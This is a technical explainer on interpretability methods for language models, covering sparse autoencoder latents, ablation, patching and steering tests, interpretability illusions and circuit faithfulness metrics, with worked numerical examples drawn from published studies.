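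For eight tasks, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. Some were in another language, some had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and some were deliberately extreme versions of the task. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these texts. This result is most relevant to sensitivity. Both methods used the same activations and labelled examples, so where logistic regression succeeded and the SAE probe failed, the model's activations still carried the information but the selected latents did not capture it.

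One reason may be that the selection picks up latents that have little to do with the concept. In a task about whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", the eight selected latents included one labelled as mentions of living rooms and another labelled as objects and materials related to scientific experiments. OpenAI's model o1 ranked the eight by the relevance of their labels. A probe that used only the top-ranked latent scored 0.024 higher on the shifted texts than one that used all eight, and the gain was 0.052 for an entailment task. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Kantamneni and colleagues also consider that the relevant latent itself may fail to fire on the new texts, in which case removing the other latents can't help.

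Hedging and absorption could both contribute to the poor results, as Chanin and colleagues suspect in *Feature Hedging*, but no experiment here separates their effects from the effect of information that the SAE fails to reconstruct at all. Eight tasks are also too few to estimate how often latents fail under a shift, and the comparison on those tasks used a single SAE.

Ordinary probes can fail on new texts too. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*) looked for SAE latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. Within a dataset, probes on the model's activations did better than these latents. On other datasets, the latents transferred inconsistently, and the probes' results also varied widely.

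When a probe and a latent disagree on unfamiliar text, the probe may be wrong. This complicates any measure of sensitivity that uses a probe to decide when the concept is present, as the absorption rate does. Spelling avoids this problem because the right answer is known for every word. For a concept like harmful requests, people would have to label examples from each kind of text where the latent is supposed to work, including texts where it never fires.

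## Does the model use the feature?

A latent can match a model's variable for harmful requests even if, as in an earlier example, the model refuses because of a separate variable for trigger phrases. The harmful-request variable predicts refusals well if most harmful requests contain a trigger phrase, but only an intervention can show that switching it on or off doesn't affect refusals.

### How information can be present but unused

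The later layers of a network read the activations through fixed weights. If the activations are A and B, and the unit that controls refusal computes

0 × A + 3 × B

then A has no effect on refusal, however large it is. A probe on the same activations can have any weights, including 1 for A and 0 for B, which recover A perfectly. The probe's success shows that some set of weights can extract A, not that the model's own weights do.

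Training puts little pressure on the model to remove such information. Most language models add each layer's output to a running total, called the residual stream, so information from the input stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The training loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next token, so an unused direction doesn't raise the loss unless it interferes with directions the model uses. The model might also use A for something other than refusal, such as the tone of its answer. A claim that the model uses a feature is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an output and a set of inputs.

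### Ablation, patching and steering

Let *x* be the activations at one layer, *z*ⱼ the activation of latent *j*, and *d*ⱼ the direction that its decoder writes. Researchers replace *x* with an edited version *x′*, let the rest of the network run, and compare the output with the original one. The three main edits are:

- Ablation: *x′* = *x* − *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ
- Patching: *x′* = *x* + (*z*ⱼ\* − *z*ⱼ)*d*ⱼ
- Steering: *x′* = *x* + *αm*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

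Ablation removes what the latent contributes. Patching replaces the latent's activation with *z*ⱼ\*, its activation on another input. Steering adds the latent's direction at a strength the researcher chooses, *αm*ⱼ, where *m*ⱼ is a reference value, such as the latent's strongest activation, and *α* is a multiplier. Some researchers edit the latent and then decode all the latents, which also replaces *x* with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. They need to compare the result with the unedited reconstruction, or they will attribute the SAE's errors to the latent.

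Ablation tests whether a latent's activity is necessary for an output, and steering tests whether adding it is sufficient. Patching can test necessity, by copying the latent's activation from a harmless prompt into a harmful one, or sufficiency, by copying it the other way. The table shows the results that ablation and steering would give for A under four possible rules for refusing.

| The model refuses when | Ablating A when A and B are both active | Steering with A when neither is active |
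|---|---|---|
| A is active | Refusal stops | Refusal starts |
| A or B is active | No change | Refusal starts |
| A and B are both active | Refusal stops | No change |
| B is active | No change | No change |

The model uses A under the first three rules, but one of the two tests does not detect this under the "or" rule and under the "and" rule. A single negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature.

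Ablating a latent also has no effect on inputs where it is inactive, because *z*ⱼ is already zero. Ablating the "harmful request" latent, for example, wouldn't affect the 405 harmful prompts it misses. The model might still use the same direction on those prompts if another latent writes it, as the latent for "short" wrote the direction for "begins with S".

### Input features and output features

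A latent's label usually describes the text on which the latent fires, and may not describe its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the two separately. It begins with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The 20 highest-scoring tokens indicate which words the latent would promote if later layers didn't alter its direction.

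The input score compares these 20 tokens with the text that activates the latent. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences in which the latent fires strongly, found the token in each where it fires most, and calculated the share of those tokens that are on the list. The output score comes from steering. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent by ten times the highest activation of any latent on that prompt. For the most probable token on the list, with rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens and probability *p*, they computed

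*P* = (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor in *P* is almost 1 for any likely token. The score is therefore roughly how much steering increases the probability of the favoured word.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on forms of the word "primary", which are also its top tokens. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. A latent in layer 22 has forms of "hair" as its top tokens, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a moderate strength made the model describe a girl whose hair was a mess.

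Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and latents in the layers between tended to score low on both. Few latents scored high on both. One that did has "contact" as its top token, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses".

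These scores measure less than the terms "input feature" and "output feature" suggest. An input score of 0 means that a latent fires on different words from the ones it promotes. The "hair" latent must still fire on some pattern in the text, perhaps on phrases where "hair" is a likely next word. The model can also use a latent that has a low output score. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with the "primary" latent, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent affected the output through what later layers do with the word "primary", not by making the model write it. A latent that makes the model refuse could also have a low output score if no single word on its list becomes more likely after "In my experience,".

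Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) draw a related conclusion in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. As Arad and colleagues summarise it, a good description of an SAE latent needs to cover both what activates the latent and how the latent affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure that effect by projecting the latent onto the vocabulary. By this standard, a description of the "primary" latent would need to mention its effect on what follows the word.

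### Testing a label against the latent's effects

Paulo and colleagues, whose pipeline for labelling latents came up earlier, define an output feature more broadly, as one that causes a property of the output that is easy to explain in ordinary language. Their intervention score tests whether a label describes that property. The researchers generate one text normally and one with the intervention for each of many prompts. A language model then estimates how probable the label is, given each text. The score is the average of

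log *p*(label | text with the intervention) − log *p*(label | normal text)

For the latent that makes Gemma 2 9B write about reputation, the label might have a log probability of −12 after a normal text and −9 after a steered one. With this difference of 3, the label is about 20 times as probable after the steered text.

Paulo and colleagues compare labels only between interventions of the same strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same words whatever the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe. They define strength as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention.

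Fixing the strength makes the labels comparable but removes information about how much each latent matters. A latent with little influence needs a larger change in its activation to reach the chosen strength, and can then get the same score as one that affects the output at its ordinary activations. A high intervention score therefore supports the claim that the label describes what the latent can do, but showing that the latent does this in normal use requires ablating it at its ordinary activations.

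### Steering compared with simpler methods

If SAE latents correspond to variables that a model uses, they should be good handles for controlling it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) put this to the test with AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, whether it addresses the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

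score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

An answer that scores 2 for the concept and for fluency but 0.5 for the instruction gets an overall score of 1.0, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the concept into text that isn't fluent or doesn't follow the instruction.

SAE latents did badly on the benchmark, where even simple baselines outperformed them. Arad and colleagues suspected that the choice of latents was partly responsible, so they repeated the SAE test after removing latents with low output scores. The table gives results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

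| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting means asking the model in words to include the concept. LoReFT, ReFT-r1 and LoRA train a small addition to the model on examples of the concept. The fifth method takes the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept, and adds it to the model's activations.

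With the filter, SAE latents scored about three times as high as in the original AxBench results, and at layer 31 they beat ReFT-r1. But the filter explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, the score had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387, three quarters of the total gain, before Arad and colleagues removed any latents. They suggest this happened because their sample of instructions was different or because the judge's ratings are unstable. At layer 20, most of the gain came from the filter. The filtered averages also include only the latents that passed, while the other methods' averages cover every concept in the benchmark, so the higher average doesn't help a user steer towards a concept whose latent failed. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the best SAE result.

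In a separate test on the base models, Arad and colleagues counted how many of a latent's top tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no real difference. Some of the improvement is expected because the output score and the count are based on the same 20 tokens. The AxBench result is better evidence because its judge uses a description of the concept.

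*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined methods that rank latents by how closely their activations correlate with the target behaviour. It found across several tasks that steering with only the top few latents did not work best. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that a ranking can leave out useful parts of a concept that the SAE has split across several latents.

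### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested whether a high auto-interpretability score is at least a sign that an SAE will be useful for steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they used one middle layer and trained five SAE designs at six sparsity levels, with L0 ranging from about 50 to 820. Every SAE had about 16,000 latents.

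The researchers evaluated 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE. For the interpretability score, they tested each label on 14 passages, ten of them random, so a judge who always answered "doesn't fire" would usually be right about 71 per cent of the time. For the steering score, they followed AxBench, trying six strengths on five instructions and testing the best strength on five more.

They compared the two scores with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of SAEs. Leaving aside ties, it is

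*τ* = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

Across the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, *τ* was 0.298 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The more interpretable SAE in a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This relationship is real but too weak to use for choosing an SAE.

The correlation also varied with sparsity. The table below shows the correlation among the 15 SAEs at each sparsity level, first for all the sampled latents and then for a small set selected for their effect on the output.

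| L0 | All sampled latents | Selected latents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Among the correlations at individual sparsity levels, only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero. Before selection, the correlations at the six levels average 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Some of the overall correlation may therefore arise because sparsity affects both scores, not because interpretability itself makes steering easier.

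To select latents, the researchers measured how much each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. They gave the model a neutral opening phrase, amplified one latent by a factor of ten, and calculated

Δ*C* = log *p*(top token before) − log *p*(top token after)

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, Δ*C* is −1.1. They looked for latents with large changes in either direction, tried several sets of them, and kept the set that steered best for each SAE. Some sets contained only one to five latents from each direction. A large Δ*C* shows that a latent influences the output, but not that the influence matches its label. For example, a latent that makes the model write a comma after everything would have a large Δ*C*.

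This selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. The reported 52.5 per cent advantage over selection by output score is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over the unselected latents. The scores themselves were 41, 37 and 13 per cent higher than with selection by output score. Choosing the best of several sets after scoring them will have inflated the results somewhat.

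After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. The researchers conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the latents that steer best, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

Selecting latents by their steering effect can hide a relationship between interpretability and steering that exists across all latents. Suppose 40 of the 100 latents in one SAE steer with a score of 0.5, compared with 20 of the 100 in a less interpretable SAE, and the rest score 0. The more interpretable SAE then has the higher average, 0.20 compared with 0.10. But if researchers keep only the best five latents from each, both SAEs score 0.5, even though the more interpretable one has twice as many latents that steer.

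Noise could also weaken the correlation, because averages over a few latents vary more than averages over 100. Across the combinations of model and SAE design, average steering scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 before selection and from 0.14 to 0.52 afterwards. Selection may have narrowed the range of effects among latents, but it did not make the SAEs' averages more alike. The interpretability score was still the average for the SAE's sampled latents, so the second correlation does not test whether the selected latents' own labels were good.

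An earlier version of the study, from October 2025, found a correlation of −0.07, but it used the percentage improvement from selection instead of the final steering score. An SAE that starts with a low score has more room for a large percentage gain. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, so using percentage improvement would lower the correlation.

The main comparison is also between averages for whole SAEs, while a researcher who has found one well-labelled latent needs to know about that latent. Interpretable SAEs could steer better on average even if, within each SAE, the interpretable latents did not. The ICLR version of the study adds some evidence on individual latents. Highly interpretable latents covered the full range of steering scores, and many latents that steered well had only moderate or low interpretability. Steering with only the most interpretable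 tenth of latents lowered the average score by 35 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and 19 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10 per cent on Qwen-2.5-3B. These comparisons are better evidence than the vanishing correlation that a good label is a poor guide to whether a latent will steer. They don't show that the model leaves well-labelled latents unused, because steering tests only whether a latent is sufficient to bring the labelled concept into the text.

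### Matching directions, inactive latents

Researchers sometimes identify a latent by its direction instead of its label, and count a known feature as recovered if the latent's decoder direction closely matches the feature's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) places recovery and causal explanation at different levels on a scale of six kinds of claim. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the gap between the two in a toy model whose true features are known.

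The toy model is trained to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature is absent from 95 per cent of inputs, and some matter more to the loss than others. After training, the model represents 22 features well and drops the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations. For each of the 22 features, he found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the feature's direction. He then presented the feature alone, ablated the matched latent and compared the fall in the feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs.

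In a good SAE, which kept four latents per input, the median ratio was 169, so ablation affected the intended feature far more than the rest. In a deliberately poor SAE, which kept 13 latents, the median was zero. For 17 of the 22 features, the matched latent never fired when the feature was present, so ablating it had no effect.

The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 77 per cent as a share of features that pass the usual bar for recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Only about 11 per cent of the features, or two or three of the 22, passed that bar in the poor SAE, so most of the 17 were paired with the nearest available latent even though it was not a good match. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over randomness, 18 of the 22 features passed the bar in the poor SAE, and three of those 18 had latents that never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and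 two had latents that never fired. The failure is therefore real, but much rarer among good matches than 77 per cent. The poor SAE's rates are also unstable, since they changed so much between runs.

A latent's encoder and decoder have separate weights, so its decoder can match a feature even when its encoder fails to detect it. Cosine similarity to the decoder measures only what the latent writes, so it doesn't show whether the latent fires at the right times.

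In the repeated experiment, the failures came from pairs of features that the toy model stores in opposite directions along one line. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (−1, 0). A latent whose encoder and decoder both point along (1, 0) receives an input of 1 when A is present and −1 when B is present. ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the latent fires on A and never on B. Its decoder has a cosine similarity of 1 to A and −1 to B, so a comparison that ignores the sign counts both features as recovered. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, storing two sparse features in opposite directions lets one dimension carry both almost perfectly if the decoder uses ReLU, while the best linear decoder explains only half of their variance.

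One latent in the good SAE matched two such features, numbers 1 and 8, with a similarity of 0.9997 to feature 8. It fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. But when Bal added the latent's direction with a negative sign, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the others changed on average. The direction was sufficient to produce feature 8, although the latent's activity was never necessary for it. "No causal effect" would therefore be a misleading summary, because the toy model does use feature 8 and its direction works for steering, even though the latent fails to detect it.

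The matching rule may be partly responsible. The SAE's activations can't be negative, so if it reconstructs feature 8 at all, some other part of the SAE must supply the opposite direction. A search that accounted for sign might find another latent that has the right direction and fires when it should.

A latent can also fail because it is not among the *k* strongest. Bal attributes most of the 17 failures in the original poor SAE to this. In the repeated experiment, one latent with a similarity of 0.92 was so close to the cutoffs that tiny rounding differences between a Linux and a Windows computer changed whether it counted as a failure.

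These rates all come from a tiny artificial model, and the detailed analysis uses only one run. Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions are unknown in a real model, so he estimated them from the difference between average activations and lowered the matching threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match above that threshold, and one of the seven latents never fired on its concept. With so few cases, the true share of matched latents that never fire on their concept could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 58 per cent.

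## When do intervention tests mislead, and what makes an explanation faithful?

Every intervention test measures the behavior of an edited model. The edit may produce activations that no text would produce, and later layers may respond to the edit itself. As a result, the test can make an unused feature look used, or the reverse.

### Edits outside the normal range

Steering often pushes activations far beyond their usual values, as in the experiments by Arad and colleagues. Suppose a feature's activation *h* stays between 0 and 2 on all ordinary text, and a later unit computes ReLU(*h* − 5). The unit's output is then always 0 on ordinary text. Steering *h* to 20 raises it to 15 and may change the model's output, even though the feature has no influence through this unit on ordinary text.

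A small edit can fail even if the model does use the feature, because the next layer may partly reverse the edit. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, while the similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is almost never below −0.1. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

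The next layer reverses edits in only some directions. If an edit adds a vector Δ and the next layer responds by adding *λ*Δ, the net change is (1 + *λ*)Δ. For the strongest directions in a layer's output, *λ* clustered around −1, which cancels the edit completely, and 0.5, which amplifies it by half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need large edits because it has to overcome this correction, which weakens once the earlier layer's output has more than doubled. They did not test steering, so this is a conjecture.

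An effect at one very high intervention strength is weak evidence that the network uses the feature, and no effect at a low strength is weak evidence that it doesn't. Results over a range of strengths, including those that occur in ordinary text, are more informative.

### What should replace the feature?

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the value from another input. Suppose a unit has an activation of 9 on harmful prompts and 7 on harmless ones, and half the prompts are harmful. On a harmful prompt, zero ablation lowers the activation by 9, mean ablation by 1, and resampling from a harmless prompt by 2. Zero ablation removes the unit's whole contribution, while the other two remove only the part that differs between prompts.

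Zero ablation and mean ablation test different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 has to continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the correct name, here "Mary". Zero ablation can disrupt the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences with other names preserves that mechanism and tests only how the model chooses between the names.

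The right replacement value also depends on the unit's normal activations. An activation of 0 is ordinary for an SAE latent but may never occur for a neuron. The mean may never occur either, since a unit whose activation is always 0 or 10 can have a mean of 5.

### Later layers can compensate

In each layer of a language model, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one layer's attention heads, a later layer often compensated for part of the lost effect.

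They describe the problem with a simple model. One part of a network contributes *x* to the output, and a later part contributes *f*:

*y* = *x* + *f*

Suppose *x* is normally 5, and *f* is 0 while the first part works but 5 when it fails. Ablating the first part lowers *x* by 5 and raises *f* by 5, so *y* doesn't change. The direct effect, with the later part held at its original value, is −5, while the total effect is 0. This backup does nothing until the ablation, unlike B in the earlier example of a model that refuses when A or B is active, so examining activations in a normal run would not reveal it.

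McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts whose answer is a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They ablated one layer's attention or MLP at a time by resampling from other prompts, and measured how this changed later layers' direct contributions to the model's top answer.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit (the score used to calculate the answer's probability). At that rate, removing a component that directly contributes 10 to the logit would lower it by only about 3. Part of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit and did so less after the ablation. Other researchers had suggested that such backups come from dropout,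 a training method that randomly disables units, but this model was trained without it.

These experiments removed whole layers, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the same happens with individual features. Measuring both the direct and total effects can reveal compensation, but measuring only the direct effect would miss most of the influence of early layers. Ablating those layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they influence the answer mainly through later layers.

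### A patch that works through an unused direction

Compensation can make an intervention test miss a feature that the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the opposite error, in which patching along a direction changes the output as intended even though the model does not normally use that direction.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two activations, (*h*₁, *h*₂), and the output is *h*₂. The activations are (1, 0) on prompts of type A and (−1, 0) on prompts of type B. The first dimension distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on both types of prompt, so it is dormant.

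Now patch from A into B along the diagonal *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The projection of A's activations onto *v* is 1/√2, and that of B's is −1/√2. Patching adds the difference between them, multiplied by *v*, to B's activations:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1. The diagonal carries part of the difference between the prompts from the disconnected dimension into the dormant one. No prompt produces the activations (0, 1).

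| What is patched from A into B | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First dimension only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second dimension only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both dimensions | (1, 0) | 0 |

Replacing all of B's activations with A's has no effect, so this layer cannot be what makes the model treat A and B differently.

MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 activations and multiplies them by a matrix that gives only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything that follows.

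Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task with the two names. Earlier work by Wang, Variengien and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 detects whether the repeated name came first or second and uses this to avoid copying it. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carries this information, both in an MLP that seemed to contribute little to the task and in the residual stream just after it. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect on the output.

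The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated name. At 100 per cent the model has no preference, and above that it prefers the repeated name.

| What is patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

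In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of a direction is the part that has no effect on the three attention heads that do most of the copying. The residual-stream direction works almost as well without this part, and patching all the residual-stream activations has a similar effect. By contrast, the MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the MLP learned anything about the task.

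SAE latents are probably less prone to this illusion than directions trained to change the output. Activations hardly vary along a dormant direction, so a latent barely reduces the reconstruction loss by writing to it. But the risk returns if researchers search many combinations of latents and keep the one that changes the output most.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept that such directions exist but dispute that they are illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the test for an illusion can also reject a direction that a network plainly uses.

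Their example is a toy network from the original paper. For an input *x*, it computes the activations (*x*, 0, *x*) and the output

*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The third activation carries the input to the output, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the third activation changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal of the first two activations also changes the output from 1 to 5, because it sets the activations to (3, 2, 1).

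The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output and patches along the remaining part. For the third activation, (0, 0, 1), the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this vector raises the output only to 1.8, which achieves 20 per cent of the intended change. By this standard, the direction the network uses would count as an illusion.

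The result depends on the length of the vector. Patching normally uses a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the code for the original experiments rescales the remaining part to that length. They say rescaling would make the result worse, but with rescaling, the patch gives the full 5, so the direction passes.

Their broader objection still holds for the toy network, because the illusory diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. The test cannot distinguish the two because this network has only one output, so what remains of any direction after the removal points the same way. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so this problem doesn't directly apply to it.

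Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a null result. The model normally prefers the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing that preference by 46.7 per cent, measured in log-odds, still leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to such tasks, so one that removes nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for any other pair.

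The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2, patching gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to describe the MLP. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the output to −1. So one could say that the layer contains two meaningful directions whose effects cancel, and that patching one of them reveals real structure.

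Makelov and colleagues think this description is possible but unlikely, because it would require strong features to cancel almost exactly, perhaps in every MLP between two components that communicate. The result with random weights supports their view. But the effect of patching the whole MLP matters more than the choice of description for judging whether the model uses this direction. Both descriptions imply that the MLP normally contributes almost nothing, on net, to the choice of name, so the success of the one-direction patch doesn't show that the model relies on that direction.

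### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Even a correct result about one feature explains only part of a behaviour, so researchers also look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task. They usually judge a circuit by three criteria that Wang and colleagues defined in their study of the two-name task.

Let *F*(*M*) be the full model's performance on the task and *F*(*C*) its performance when everything outside the circuit *C* is ablated. The circuit is faithful if

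*F*(*C*) ≈ *F*(*M*)

A circuit can be faithful and still omit a backup. Suppose that in the model that refuses when A or B is active, both latents are active on every harmful test prompt. A circuit containing only A reproduces every refusal, so it is perfectly faithful. But removing A stops the circuit from refusing, while the full model still refuses because B is active.

Completeness is meant to catch this. A circuit is complete if removing any set *K* of its components has the same effect in the circuit as in the full model:

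*F*(*C* without *K*) ≈ *F*(*M* without *K*)

The circuit with only A fails when *K* is A, while a circuit with both latents passes. Checking every set becomes impractical as circuits grow, because a circuit with just 20 components has more than a million sets. Researchers have to test a selection, which may not include the set that would reveal a missing part.

The whole model is always faithful and complete, so a third criterion, minimality, is needed to keep explanations small by excluding latents that never make a difference. A circuit is minimal if, for each component *v*, there is a set *K* of other components such that removing *v* changes performance once *K* is gone. In the circuit with A and B, removing A alone has no effect, but removing it after B stops the refusals, so A belongs in the circuit.

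### The same circuit can score above 100 or below 0 per cent

Miller and colleagues examined how far the faithfulness score depends on the way researchers measure it. For the two-name task, the score is

100 × (preference for the correct name with the circuit) / (preference with the full model)

Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87 per cent for their circuit. They replaced the output of each component outside it with an average over similar sentences about three different people. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

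- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100 per cent in one version.
- Resampling instead of using the mean lowered the score.
- Ablating components at every token, instead of leaving them intact at the tokens specified by the circuit, also lowered it.
- Calculating the mean from more sentences raised the score.

Some combinations gave scores below 0 per cent, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. If Wang and colleagues had seen results like these, they would have been much less confident in the circuit and might have chosen different connections.

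The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100 per cent, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, an average of 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages varied widely between real prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands. A percentage can become that large when the full model has almost no preference.

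Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit specified as a set of connections should be tested by ablating connections. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from code, so its algorithm is known. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection seems essential, but resampling puts back the same positions, so it seems unnecessary.

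Earlier researchers used resampling to find the circuit automatically, then compared the result with the connections needed under zero ablation. None of their three search methods recovered that circuit completely. All three did after Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to test connections and also used resampling to define the correct circuit. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, the inputs and the performance measure.

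### Causal scrubbing

A circuit specifies which components matter, but usually not what their activations mean. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test both. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about which differences between inputs a component responds to. If the hypothesis is correct, swapping the component's activations between two inputs that don't differ in those ways should not affect the behaviour.

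Suppose researchers hypothesize that a model refuses because of its "harmful request" latent, and that this latent depends only on whether a request is harmful. To test this, they would replace the latent's activation on each prompt with its activation on another prompt from the same category (harmful or harmless). They would also replace the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random prompts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should refuse as often as before.

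The latent from the earlier example would fail this test. It fires on only 95 of the 500 harmful prompts, so swapping in its activation from another harmful prompt would switch it off about 81 per cent of the time. If the model's refusals depended on the latent, most refusals on the 95 prompts where it was active would disappear. Ordinary ablation might confirm that the latent is used, but scrubbing would also show that "harmful request" is the wrong description of it.

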